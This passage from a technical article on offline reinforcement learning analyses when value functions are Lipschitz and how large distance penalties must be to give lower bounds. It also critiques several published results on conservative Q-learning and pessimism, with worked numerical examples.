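A one-dimensional example shows what happens when the condition fails. The state $s$ lies between −1 and 1 and doubles at every step until it reaches the edge, where it stays. The reward is $s$, there are no actions to choose, and $\gamma=0.9$. The reward and transition functions are both continuous, with $L_r=1$ and $L_T=2$, but $\gamma L_T=1.8$.

From $s=0$ the state never moves, so $V(0)=0$. From $s=2^{-n}$ it takes $n$ steps to reach 1 and then earns 1 forever, which gives

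$$V(2^{-n}) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}0.9^t\,2^{t-n} + \frac{0.9^n}{1-0.9} = 11.25\times0.9^n - 1.25\times2^{-n}.$$

| Start | Value | Slope of the line from $V(0)=0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-5}$ (0.031) | 6.6 | 211 |
| $2^{-10}$ (0.00098) | 3.9 | 4,015 |
| $2^{-20}$ (about a millionth) | 1.4 | 1.4 million |
| $2^{-30}$ (about a billionth) | 0.48 | 512 million |

Each halving of the distance multiplies the slope by about 1.8, so $V$ has no Lipschitz constant. It is still continuous and satisfies a Hölder condition. Since $0.9^n = (2^{-n})^\alpha$ for $\alpha=\ln(1/0.9)/\ln 2\approx0.15$, the table's values all lie below $11.25\,s^{0.15}$. $V$ is linear between consecutive powers of two and the power curve is concave, so the bound holds for every $s$ from 0 to 1.

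A distance penalty can therefore fail to give a lower bound close to the data, where one would trust it most. Suppose the dataset contains only $s=0$, and the learned function is exact there and flat around it. The true value on the negative side is the mirror image of the positive side, so at $s=-2^{-10}$ it is −3.9. A penalty weight of 100 subtracts only 0.1 at that point, which is too little to bring the estimate below the true value. The same weight is large enough at all distances above about 0.07. A larger weight shrinks the region where the bound fails but does not eliminate it.

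Replacing the penalty with $11.25\,d^{0.15}$ restores the lower bound, but the bound is then not very informative. The values range only from −10 to 10, and the penalty is still about 1 when the new point is at a distance of $10^{-7}$ from the recorded one.

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, prove a general version of this result. They use the maximal Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$, the rate at which the fastest-separating nearby trajectories move apart: a gap of $\delta$ grows roughly like $\delta e^{\lambda t}$. For a deterministic environment and policy with states in a bounded region, there are two cases:

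- If $\lambda<\ln(1/\gamma)$, the value is Lipschitz at the state in question, with a constant proportional to $1/(1-\gamma e^\lambda)$.
- If $\lambda>\ln(1/\gamma)$, the proof guarantees only a Hölder condition with exponent $\ln(1/\gamma)/\lambda$.

An initial gap of $\delta$ between two trajectories takes about $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps to grow to the size of the whole region. After that the trajectories may earn entirely different rewards, but the remaining discount weight is only $\gamma^{\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda} = \delta^{\ln(1/\gamma)/\lambda}$, which gives the exponent $\ln(1/\gamma)/\lambda$. The doubling system has $\lambda=\ln 2$, and Wang and colleagues use a close relative of it to show that no larger exponent can be proved in general. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the doubling system's exponent from 0.15 to about 0.015.

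Doubling is not chaotic, and its value function is well behaved everywhere except at zero. In a chaotic system, trajectories separate from almost every starting point, and the value function can be fractal, with new detail at every scale. The theorem gives the same exponent for a policy's total cost as a function of the policy's parameters, and Wang and colleagues measured the roughness of that function in experiments. They drew random parameters for small neural-network policies and moved them in tiny steps along an estimated gradient. For an inverted pendulum, the cost was smooth. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion, they estimated a Hölder exponent of 0.43 at $\gamma=0.9$, and at 0.99 the curve had no visible slope. For Hopper, the curve was almost a straight line at $\gamma=0.8$, began to roughen at 0.9 and was as jagged as the acrobot's at 0.99.

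These tests are indirect evidence about $L^*$, because they vary policy parameters instead of states and actions, and they use random policies, whereas $Q^*$ assumes optimal behaviour. The simulations also stop after 1,000 steps, and Wang and colleagues point out that a finite horizon with differentiable dynamics always gives a smooth function. The functions that look rough in the plots are therefore smooth at a fine enough scale. However, a slope in the millions would still make a distance penalty as useless as an infinite slope would.

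*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) describes the Lyapunov exponent as typically positive in many continuous-control environments. The Lipschitz guarantee breaks only if the exponent exceeds $\ln(1/\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ that threshold is about 0.01 per step, so even a small positive exponent can exceed it.

### Jumps

Some value functions are not even continuous. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step and the episode ends when its torso drops below 0.7 metres. With $\gamma=0.99$, if a good policy can still recover from 0.701 metres, its value there is nearly 100, but at 0.699 metres the value is zero. A recorded state on the safe side therefore does not usefully bound the value two millimetres lower. The interval estimates of Tang and colleagues lose their guarantee in a task with such a discontinuity, whatever Lipschitz constant they use.

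Contact can have the same effect. A ball that comes down on the edge of a table may bounce onto it or fall to the floor, depending on a tiny difference in position. Obstacles also create jumps when the metric ignores them. Suppose a goal worth 1 lies right behind a two-centimetre wall, and walking around the wall takes 100 steps. The value is about 1 on the goal's side and $0.99^{100}\approx0.37$ on the other, a slope of over 30 per metre that grows as the wall gets thinner. Using walking distance instead of straight-line distance removes this jump, because the two sides are then far apart.

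A reward with a threshold, such as 1 for reaching a goal region and 0 elsewhere, has no finite $L_r$, but the resulting jumps in value may be small. Suppose the agent moves up to 0.1 metres per step and the episode ends at the goal. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value drops by 1% for each extra step needed to reach the goal. Each drop is at most 0.01, so two states $h$ metres apart differ in value by at most $0.1h+0.01$. A linear penalty plus a constant of 0.01 would cover this difference. Covering the robot's fall would take a constant of nearly 100, which is the entire range of values.

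Noise can turn a jump in the value function into a slope. Suppose a ball near a ridge rolls into a valley worth 100 on one side or 0 on the other, after a random push moves it by up to 0.1 in either direction. As the starting position moves across the ridge, the chance of reaching the valley worth 100 rises steadily over a width of 0.2, so the value has a finite but still very steep slope of 500. Randomness in the policy's actions smooths the value less as that randomness shrinks. Wang and colleagues construct a random policy whose action distribution changes at a Lipschitz rate in Wasserstein distance as the randomness goes to zero, and the expected cost still follows the same small Hölder exponent.

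A designer can also smooth the reward. Blondé and colleagues cite Hafner and Riedmiller, who recommend this for "jumpy" rewards because sharp changes are hard for a network to represent. In their own imitation experiments, where the reward is itself a trained network, agents learned almost nothing unless training penalised steep gradients in that reward. With the penalty, they came close to the expert. These results concern stable learning; for a lower bound on the original task, the smooth reward must also stay at or below the true one everywhere, so that its optimal values do too. A ramp that rises from 0 at the rim of a goal region of radius one centimetre to 1 at its centre meets this requirement, but its Lipschitz constant is large, at $L_r=100$ per metre.

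### Value functions that are smoother than the formula suggests

The condition $\gamma L_T<1$ is sufficient for a Lipschitz value function but not necessary. Wang and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, a constant cost, which makes the value constant however chaotic the dynamics are. Less trivially, separating trajectories don't stop the value function from being Lipschitz if the reward depends only on features that stay close. The Hölder exponent given by Wang and colleagues is tight when the rewards continue to reflect the growing distance between trajectories.

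A poor choice of units can also make the condition fail. For example, if a state has two coordinates that evolve as $s_1'=0.5s_1+10s_2$ and $s_2'=0.5s_2$, then $L_T$ is about 10 in straight-line distance, although both coordinates eventually shrink to zero. Weighting differences in $s_2$ a hundred times as heavily reduces $L_T$ to about 0.55, and at $\gamma=0.99$ the bound on $L^*$ becomes $2.2\,L_r$, with $L_r$ measured in the new metric. However, data that differ only in $s_2$ are then a hundred times farther away.

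The most useful refinement accounts for the policy's corrections. If the doubling system accepts an action $a$ between −1 and 1, then $s'=2s+a$, again with a stop at the edges. The policy $\pi(s)=-1.5s$, which the action limits allow for $|s|$ up to 2/3, halves the state at each step, and so halves the distance between states. The formula for $Q^\pi$ does not include this correction and gives a growth factor of $L_T(1+L_\pi)=2\times2.5=5$. *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* makes a similar argument for multi-agent systems.

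According to that 2026 paper, existing conditions are conservative because they use only worst-case properties of the environment and leave out the policy's smoothing effect.

Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, work out the case of a policy that never drives states apart. Their tasks consist of moving an object, such as a lens, to a target position, and the reward is minus the distance that remains after each move. Let $F(s)$ be the next state under the policy, and suppose that $F(s)$ and $F(s')$ are never farther apart than $s$ and $s'$. The rewards from the two states then differ by at most the distance between them, and so do the positions from which the policy continues. The constant of $V^\pi$ satisfies $L\le1+\gamma L$, which gives

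$$L_{V^\pi}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

The result is guaranteed only if the episode does not end at the target. With termination, the value inside the goal region is zero, and the proof does not cover pairs of states with one inside and one outside. For example, a policy that leaves the object where it is meets the assumption, since it keeps all distances the same. But with a goal region of radius 0.1 and $\gamma=0.99$, its value jumps from −10 just outside the region to 0 just inside. Schmähling and colleagues also concede that many positioning policies used in practice do not meet the assumption everywhere.

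If the policy shrinks all distances by a factor $c<1$, the same argument without termination gives $c/(1-\gamma c)$. For $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$ that is 0.99, compared with 100 for a policy that merely preserves distances. The benefit extends to actions the policy would not take. Since $Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma V^\pi(T(s,a))$, the environment acts without the policy's correction for one step only, and

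$$L_{Q^\pi}\le L_r+\gamma L_T L_{V^\pi}$$

holds for any finite $L_T$, including values far above $1/\gamma$.

A value function with no global Lipschitz constant can still have a finite one on part of the state space. In the doubling system with actions, let the reward be $-|s|$ and $\gamma=0.9$. When $|s|\le0.5$, the optimal action returns the system to zero in one step, so $V^*(s)=-|s|$ and the Lipschitz constant is 1. When $|s|$ is between 0.5 and 0.75, the return takes two steps and the constant for that region is 2.8. From 0.75 to 0.875 it is about 6, and it keeps growing towards the edge, where the strongest action can only hold the state in place.

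A regional constant is enough for the error bound if it covers both the new pair and its nearest recorded neighbour, but it is difficult to know that it does. From $s=0.4$, actions between −1 and −0.3 lead to next states where $V^*$ has Lipschitz constant 1, and $Q^*$ changes by at most 0.9 per unit of action. The action 0.19 leads to 0.99, from which the system can still recover, while the action 0.2 leads to the edge, and their true values differ by about 5. This difference cannot be detected from a dataset that contains only actions between −1 and −0.3.

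## How large a distance penalty must be to give a lower bound

Suppose that $Q^*$ does have a finite Lipschitz constant $L^*$, that the learned function $\hat Q$ has constant $\hat L$, and that the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair in the dataset. For a pair $x$ outside the dataset, the penalised estimate $\hat Q(x)-\lambda\,d(x,D)$ is then at or below $Q^*(x)$ whenever

$$\lambda \;\ge\; \hat L + L^* + \frac{\varepsilon}{d(x,D)}.$$

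### The proof, with numbers

Let $x_i$ be the nearest recorded pair to $x$ and write $d$ for $d(x,D)$. Only overestimates can break a lower bound, so the upper half of the earlier error bound for fitted functions is enough:

$$\hat Q(x) \;\le\; \hat Q(x_i)+\hat L d \;\le\; Q^*(x_i)+\varepsilon+\hat L d \;\le\; Q^*(x)+L^*d+\varepsilon+\hat L d.$$

Subtracting $\lambda d$ from both ends gives

$$\hat Q(x)-\lambda d \;\le\; Q^*(x)+\varepsilon-(\lambda-\hat L-L^*)\,d.$$

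The right-hand side is at most $Q^*(x)$ when $(\lambda-\hat L-L^*)\,d\ge\varepsilon$, and dividing by $d$ gives the condition on $\lambda$.

No smaller weight guarantees a lower bound under these assumptions alone. The learned function may be $\varepsilon$ too high at $x_i$ and, between $x_i$ and $x$, rise as fast as its Lipschitz constant allows while the true function falls as fast as its own constant allows. All three inequalities are then equalities. Underestimates at recorded pairs don't break the lower bound, so $\varepsilon$ could be the largest overestimate in the data instead of the largest error. A low training loss does not bound $\varepsilon$, because $\varepsilon$ measures error relative to the true values and the training targets are partly estimates.

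Take $\hat L=3$, $L^*=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$.

| Distance to the data | Amount to subtract, $8d+0.2$ | Weight $\lambda$ needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 28 |
| 0.001 | 0.208 | 208 |

The required penalty is modest near the data, where it approaches 0.2. The weight $\lambda$ must still grow there, because any fixed multiple of the distance approaches zero. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, no finite $\lambda$ gives a lower bound arbitrarily close to the data.

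There are two ways to repair this. One is to subtract $\lambda d+\varepsilon$ everywhere, with $\lambda=\hat L+L^*$. That gives a lower bound at every pair, including the recorded ones. The other is to subtract only a multiple of the distance and claim the bound only at distances of at least some radius $r$, with

$$\lambda = \hat L+L^*+\frac{\varepsilon}{r}.$$

For $r=0.1$, this weight is 10. At a distance $d<r$ from the data, the estimate can be too high by at most $\varepsilon(1-d/r)$, which is 0.1 at $d=0.05$.

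The offset is usually the better choice. Subtracting 0.2 from every action's estimate doesn't change which action has the highest one, whereas raising the weight from 8 to 10 penalizes distant actions more. At distance 5, the total penalty is 50 with the larger weight and 40.2 with the offset.

### Errors in a published version

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, gives a theorem of this form as the justification for a distance penalty in offline learning. The appendix contains the same three-step argument, and that part is correct. The stated theorem is not. It requires

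$$\lambda\ge\hat L+L^*+\frac{\varepsilon}{d_{\min}}$$

and concludes that the penalised estimate is at or below $Q^*$ at every state-action pair.

Recorded pairs are a counterexample because their distance $d$ to the data is zero, which makes the penalty zero for any $\lambda$. If $\hat Q=Q^*+0.2$ everywhere, the penalized estimate is still 0.2 too high at every recorded pair. The proof does not cover this case because it divides by $d$.

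The definition of $d_{\min}$ is also wrong. Wanjari defines it as the smallest distance from a given pair to any pair outside the dataset. An unseen pair is itself outside the dataset, so its $d_{\min}$ is zero. A recorded pair in a continuous space has unseen pairs arbitrarily close to it, so its $d_{\min}$ is also zero and no finite $\lambda$ meets the condition. The proof uses the smallest distance from any unseen pair to the data, which is presumably the intended definition. This distance is also zero in a continuous space. It is positive if the possible pairs are separated, such as on a grid with a spacing of 0.1, and a weight of 10 would then cover every unseen pair in the example above.

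A smaller mistake is that the statement lists only the two Lipschitz assumptions, although the proof also uses the bound $\varepsilon$ on the on-data error.

The justification of the assumptions is a more serious problem. Wanjari calls both Lipschitz conditions "reasonable given their neural network structure and ReLU" (a ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise). A finite network of such units does have a Lipschitz constant, so the argument works for $\hat Q$, though the constant may be enormous. It has no bearing on $Q^*$, which is not a network. Zhu and Yu need an assumption on the true transition probabilities before they can derive a constant for $Q^*$. *Minimax Optimal Q Learning with Nearest Neighbors* (2023) derives one under a different condition, that the probability density of the next state changes smoothly with the current state:

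$$L = L_r+\gamma\,C_p\,Q_m,$$

where $C_p$ measures how fast the density changes and $Q_m$ is the largest possible value. This constant, which compares different states under the same action, is finite for every $\gamma$ below 1, without the condition $\gamma L_T<1$. But deterministic environments have no such density, so the result does not apply to them. A network fitted to the doubling system described earlier would have a finite $\hat L$, while the function it was trying to fit has no $L^*$ at all.

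With the offset, or with a radius $r$ in place of $d_{\min}$, the theorem holds wherever $Q^*$ is Lipschitz and $\lambda$ is large enough for the true constants. But the corrected theorem does not apply to the output of Wanjari's algorithm, Geo-IQL, which subtracts penalties from recorded rewards during training, not from the finished $\hat Q$.

### Starting from the nearest recorded value

The learned function's constant $\hat L$ enters the condition only because the estimate uses the network's output at $x$. If we use its output at the nearest recorded pair instead, the first step of the proof disappears:

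$$\hat Q(x_i)-\lambda d \;\le\; Q^*(x_i)+\varepsilon-\lambda d \;\le\; Q^*(x)+\varepsilon-(\lambda-L^*)\,d.$$

A penalty weight of $L^*$, with the offset $\varepsilon$, is now enough to give a lower bound. In the example, the weight falls from 8 to 5, and choosing it no longer requires knowing how steep the network is between data points.

This bound is also never worse than the other one. Since $\hat Q(x)-\hat L d\le\hat Q(x_i)$, subtracting $L^*d+\varepsilon$ from both sides gives

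$$\hat Q(x)-(\hat L+L^*)\,d-\varepsilon \;\le\; \hat Q(x_i)-L^*d-\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the network's value at the nearest recorded pair is 10 and $d=0.5$. The lower bound from this value is $10-2.5-0.2=7.3$. The network's output at $x$ can be anywhere from 8.5 to 11.5, so subtracting the full penalty of 4.2 gives a bound between 4.3 and 7.3. The network's prediction at an unseen pair therefore never gives a tighter lower bound than its values on the data.

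Using every recorded pair instead of only the nearest can improve the bound further:

$$\max_i\big[\hat Q(x_i)-L^*\,d(x,x_i)\big]-\varepsilon.$$

This is the earlier lower envelope, built on learned values and lowered by their largest error. *Coarse-Grained Smoothness for RL in Metric Spaces* (2021) gives the same kind of upper and lower bounds from known values and a known constant, and traces Lipschitz assumptions through earlier reinforcement learning methods based on nearest neighbours. The envelope is also continuous, whereas the version using only the nearest pair can jump where the nearest recorded pair changes. Both versions require a search through the dataset for each value, but evaluating a network alone does not.

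### What the lower bound costs

A lower bound can be correct and useless, so we also need to know how far below the truth it may fall. The network's output at $x$ can be too low by as much as it can be too high, $(\hat L+L^*)d+\varepsilon$, and the penalty then subtracts the same amount again:

$$Q^*(x)-\big[\hat Q(x)-(\hat L+L^*)d-\varepsilon\big] \;\le\; 2\varepsilon+2(\hat L+L^*)\,d.$$

In the example, the required penalty is 2.0 at a distance of 0.1 and 16.4 at a distance of 1. Starting from the nearest recorded value replaces $\hat L+L^*$ with $L^*$, which reduces the penalties to 1.4 and 10.4.

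These gaps are large if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, because all true values lie between 0 and 10. Zero is a lower bound that needs no data, so a sensible algorithm raises any negative estimate to zero. If the network's output does not exceed 10, the penalised estimate is zero or less beyond a distance of about 1.2, and the guarantee no longer distinguishes between actions.

The effect on the choice of action is stronger than these figures suggest. Let $x$ be an unseen action in a recorded state, and suppose that its nearest recorded pair $x_i$ lies in the same state. With the full weight,

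$$\hat Q(x)-(\hat L+L^*)\,d \;\le\; \hat Q(x_i)-L^*d,$$

so the recorded action always has the higher estimate, however good the unseen action looks. If the recorded action has a learned value of 10, an unseen action half a unit away can have a network value of at most 11.5, and a penalty of 4 reduces that to 7.5. A weight of 2 would leave it at 10.5 and the policy would try it, but then the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The offset makes no difference here, since it lowers both actions equally.

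A policy trained this way can still do better than the one that collected the data. If the dataset contains several actions for a state, the policy can choose the best of them. It can also choose an action recorded in a nearby state. Suppose the only action recorded in the present state has a learned value of 10, while an action recorded in a state 0.05 away has a learned value of 12. The network's value for that second action in the present state is at least 11.85. Subtracting the penalty of 0.4 leaves at least 11.45, which is still above 10, so the policy prefers the second action. The full penalty rules out improvement by interpolating or extrapolating from one state's recorded actions to a better action that nobody tried nearby.

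### The value of the chosen policy

$Q^*$ is the expected return when all later actions are optimal. A policy chosen from penalised estimates usually does not take optimal actions, so its expected return may be far below a lower bound on $Q^*$.

A task with two steps is enough to show this. The start offers one action, which earns nothing and leads to a second state. There a good action earns 10 and a bad one earns 0, and the episode ends (with no discounting). The good action is far from the data and a penalty of 11 lowers its estimate to −1. The other penalties are small or zero:

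| State | Action | True $Q^*$ | Penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | continue | 10 | 9 |
| Second | good | 10 | −1 |
| Second | bad | 0 | 0 |

Every estimate is at or below the true optimal value, as the theorem guarantees. But the policy compares estimates of −1 and 0, takes the bad action and earns 0, although the estimate at the start was 9. A hospital that treated the 9 as a cautious forecast of this policy's performance would greatly overestimate it.

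The estimates in the table are inconsistent with each other. The start has an estimate of 9 even though nothing above 0 is available at the next state. A penalised estimate $\tilde Q$ is a lower bound on the return of its own policy if it satisfies

$$\tilde Q(s,a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\tilde Q(s',a')\big]$$

at every pair. The policy takes the action that achieves the maximum, so we can apply the inequality again to the $\tilde Q$ on the right, and then again. After $k$ rounds, the right-hand side consists of $k$ steps of rewards that the policy really earns plus an estimate with weight $\gamma^k$. For bounded estimates and $\gamma<1$ that last term vanishes as $k$ grows, which leaves $\tilde Q\le Q^\pi$.

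Subtracting distances from a finished $\hat Q$ generally destroys this property, because it may lower the next state's values by more than the current state's. One can also fix a policy $\pi$ first and apply the penalty theorem to $Q^\pi$, with the Lipschitz constant of $Q^\pi$ in place of $L^*$ and $\varepsilon$ measured against $Q^\pi$. This gives a lower bound for that policy only. If the penalised estimate then leads to different actions, the policy has changed and the bound does not apply to the new policy.

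### Lower bounds at every pair and on average

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) guarantees a lower bound on the value of the policy itself, but only on average over the policy's actions. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, without the term that raises the values of recorded actions and with a large enough weight $\alpha$ on the term that lowers values, the estimate is at or below $Q^\pi$ for every action in every recorded state. They prefer the average bound because evaluating and improving a policy uses only the policy's overall value, which a bound for each action underestimates more.

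The difference is easy to compute for one state and one step. Let the actions A and B both be worth exactly 5. The behaviour policy chose A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the learned policy chooses each half the time. If $\mu(a)$ is the learned policy's probability of an action and $\beta(a)$ the behaviour policy's, minimising the loss subtracts $\alpha\mu/\beta$ from each value in the version that only lowers values, and $\alpha(\mu/\beta-1)$ in CQL. With $\alpha=1$:

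| | True value | Lowering term only | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.375 | 5.375 |
| B | 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Average under the policy | 5 | 3.44 | 4.44 |

CQL's average is closer to 5 and still below it, but its estimate for A is too high. If the policy switches to always choosing A, its estimated value is 5.375 until the next round of training. Refitting for the new policy lowers A to 4.75, as the theorem requires, and raises B to 6, because B now appears only in the term that raises values. A bound on the average therefore holds only for the policy used in training. The common version of CQL reduces this problem by lowering the highest estimates most, whichever policy is current.

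The two guarantees also cover different actions. Kumar and colleagues assume that every action has a positive frequency in every recorded state, so their analysis does not cover unseen actions. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\mu/\beta$ grows without limit. The distance penalty remains finite even for an action with no data, but requires assuming $L^*$.

Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, try to combine the two approaches. Their method lowers the value of an action only if it is farther than a threshold $\delta$ from the nearest action recorded in the same state, and they describe the result as a pointwise lower bound. What their theorem states is weaker:

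$$\hat Q(s,a)\le Q(s,a)+\varepsilon,$$

for environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and for some sufficiently large weight $\alpha$. Within the threshold they assume that the error is at most $\varepsilon$. A Lipschitz argument could derive such an $\varepsilon$ for a given threshold. With the constants used above and $\delta=0.1$ it would be $8\times0.1+0.2=1.0$, five times the error on the data.

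Beyond the threshold, the weight must exceed a ratio that contains the true Q-values. The proof shows that a suitable weight exists, but not how to find it without knowing those values. In their experiments, Shimizu and colleagues set the weight separately for each task, from 0.05 to 15.

One step of the proof assumes that lowering the values of distant actions never raises the value of any other action. This isn't true in general, and linear models don't guarantee it. When a straight line is fitted to three equally spaced points, lowering the target at one end by 1 raises the line at the other end by one sixth. A distance penalty subtracted after training avoids this problem because it changes each estimate separately.

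### How much a cautious policy can lose

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a general result about the return of a cautious policy. They consider tasks of $H$ steps and subtract a penalty $\Gamma(x)$ inside every Bellman backup, before the result becomes part of the estimate for earlier steps. Their condition on the penalty is that, with high probability, it is at least as large as the error of the estimated backup at every pair and every step. The return of the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ then falls short of the optimal policy's by at most

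$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The expectation runs over the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. Large penalties elsewhere do not affect the bound.

The shortfall at a state-action pair is the amount by which its estimate lies below its exact backup. The estimated backup is wrong by at most $\Gamma$ in either direction, and the algorithm then subtracts $\Gamma$, so every shortfall is between 0 and $2\Gamma$. The learned policy's true return equals its estimated return plus the shortfalls along its own path, so it is at least the estimate. The optimal policy's return exceeds the same estimate by at most the sum of the shortfalls along the optimal path, because the learned policy takes the action with the highest estimate at each step. The two returns therefore differ by at most the sum of $2\Gamma$ along the optimal path.

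The competitor in this argument need not be optimal. *MOPO* (2020), which penalises the rewards of a learned model of the environment, guarantees that the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that keeps to states and actions with small uncertainty. If the optimal policy strays far from the data, comparing with a good policy that stays close to the data may give a better guarantee.

In the two-step task, moving the penalty inside the backup lowers the estimate at the start from 9 to at most 0. This is a correct lower bound on the policy's return, but the policy still takes the bad action. The penalty on the optimal path is at least 11, so the theorem allows a loss of 22, and the actual loss is only 10.

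Penalizing uncertain actions helps only when the data cover good behaviour. Jin and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a one-step choice in which a rarely tried action looks best by luck. Suppose that rewards have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and that the data contain 100 rewards for action A and one for action B. If the true averages are 0.5 for A and 0 for B, picking the action with the higher observed average selects B about 31% of the time. A penalty of $2/\sqrt n$ for an action tried $n$ times subtracts 0.2 from A and 2 from B, which reduces the chance of selecting B to about 1%. But if B is the better action by 0.5, the same penalty lowers the chance of selecting it from 69% to 10%.

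For environments with a finite number of states $S$, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method whose penalties depend on counts and observed variances. With rewards between 0 and 1, the number of transitions it needs to come within $\eta$ of the optimal return is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\eta^2},$$

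and no method can need substantially fewer in the worst case. $C^*$ is the largest ratio between how often the optimal policy visits a pair and how often the data do. With 1,000 states, $C^*=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\eta=0.5$, the formula gives 8 million. If the optimal policy ever visits a pair that the data distribution never produces, $C^*$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

A valid penalty can still be larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes penalties based on the full range of values as overly pessimistic, and supports using ones that shrink where the next state's value varies little. A distance penalty with one global Lipschitz constant has a similar weakness, because the steepest place in the space determines the constant used everywhere.

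The theorem of Jin and colleagues applies to a distance penalty $\Gamma(x)=\lambda\,d(x,D)+\varepsilon$ if $\Gamma$ is at least as large as the error of each backup. The penalty is then finite, and the guarantee possibly useful, for a competitor that visits unseen pairs close to recorded ones. Suppose the task has 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and $\Gamma=8d+0.2$. A competitor that stays within 0.05 of the data has a penalty of up to 0.6 per step. The bound on the loss is twice the total penalty, or 12, which exceeds the maximum return of 10. If $\varepsilon$ is instead 0.01 and the competitor stays within 0.005 of the data, the bound is 1. Here $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ must bound the error of one backup of the current estimate, so the constant $L^*$ of the optimal value function is no longer the right choice for $\lambda$.

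## Carrying the bound through the Bellman recursion

The offset $\varepsilon$ in the lower bound on $Q^*$ can be large even when the training loss is zero, because the training targets are partly the network's own estimates. Its maximum size depends on how far the next state-action pairs in those targets are from the data.

### From training loss to on-data error

Suppose that transitions and rewards are deterministic and that the network fits every target exactly. At each recorded pair $x_i$, with next state $s'_i$,

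$$\hat Q(x_i)=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s'_i,a'),\qquad Q^*(x_i)=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s'_i,a').$$

Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the reward and leaves $\gamma$ times the difference between the two maxima. If the learned maximum is too high, the excess is at most the error of $\hat Q$ at the action that $\hat Q$ rates highest. If it is too low, the shortfall is at most the error at the truly best action. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance from any of these next pairs to the data. The earlier error bound for fitted functions limits the error there to $(\hat L+L^*)\delta+\varepsilon$. Hence $\varepsilon\le\gamma\big[(\hat L+L^*)\delta+\varepsilon\big]$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

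$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{\gamma(\hat L+L^*)\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\hat L+L^*=8$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 39.6. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, true values lie between 0 and 100, so the error at a recorded pair could be nearly two fifths of that range even though every next pair is within 0.05 of the data. If the network misses its targets by up to $\tau$, the bound grows by $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, so a miss of 0.01 adds 1.

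A single recorded transition is enough to produce an error of exactly 39.6. Suppose the state $s$ is a number between 0 and 0.05, and there are no actions to choose. The system moves from every state to 0.05 and stays there, and the reward is $-5s$. The true value is $-0.25/(1-0.99)=-25$ at 0.05 and $0.99\times(-25)=-24.75$ at 0, so the true function has Lipschitz constant 5. The dataset contains one transition, from 0 to 0.05 with reward 0. The learned function $\hat Q(s)=14.85+3s$ equals 15 at 0.05, so the target for state 0 is $0+0.99\times15=14.85$. This matches $\hat Q(0)$, so the training loss is zero, but the estimate at state 0 is $14.85-(-24.75)=39.6$ too high.

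Starting from the learned value at the nearest recorded pair removed $\hat L$ from the penalty weight, but this helps less after training on backed-up targets, because $\varepsilon$ then depends on $\hat L$.

### When an estimate lies below the value of a policy

The earlier condition for a lower bound, that an estimate nowhere exceeds its own backup, also works for any fixed policy $\pi$. If a bounded function $Q$ satisfies

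$$Q(s,a)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big],\qquad a'\sim\pi(s'),$$

at every state-action pair, then $Q\le Q^\pi$ everywhere. Violations of the condition have a limited effect. Suppose that $Q$ exceeds its own backup by up to $\beta$ at some pairs, and let $\Delta$ be the largest amount by which $Q$ exceeds $Q^\pi$ (strictly, the supremum). Since $Q^\pi$ equals its own backup, $\Delta\le\beta+\gamma\Delta$, so $Q$ is at most $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ too high. Setting $\beta=0$ proves the condition itself.

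The condition has to hold at every pair, but we can check it only at recorded ones. The learned function in the example meets it at state 0, where the estimate equals its backup. At 0.05 the estimate is 15, while the true backup is $-0.25+0.99\times15=14.6$. Dividing the excess of 0.4 by $1-\gamma$ gives 40, which is exactly how far the estimate lies above the true value of −25. The dataset has no reward recorded at 0.05, so we could not have found this violation from the data.

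A Lipschitz assumption can fill this gap if the recursion includes the penalty. Researchers have included it either by chaining recorded transitions or by rebuilding the lower envelope after every backup.

### Chaining recorded transitions

Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, in *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, bound the return of a fixed sequence of actions without fitting a value function. They assume a deterministic environment, a finite set of actions, an undiscounted task of $H$ steps, and known limits $L_r$ and $L_T$ on how fast the reward and the next state change with the current state.

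To bound the return from a start state, we pick one recorded transition for each step, with the required action. The recorded transitions usually do not join up. The first begins near the start state, the second begins near the state where the first ended, and so on. Fonteneau and his co-authors call such a chain a broken trajectory. Write $i_t$ for the transition picked at step $t$ and $j_t$ for the length of the jump needed to reach its first state. The true return is then at least

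$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big[r_{i_t}-L_{H-t}\,j_t\big],\qquad L_N=L_r\big(1+L_T+\dots+L_T^{N-1}\big).$$

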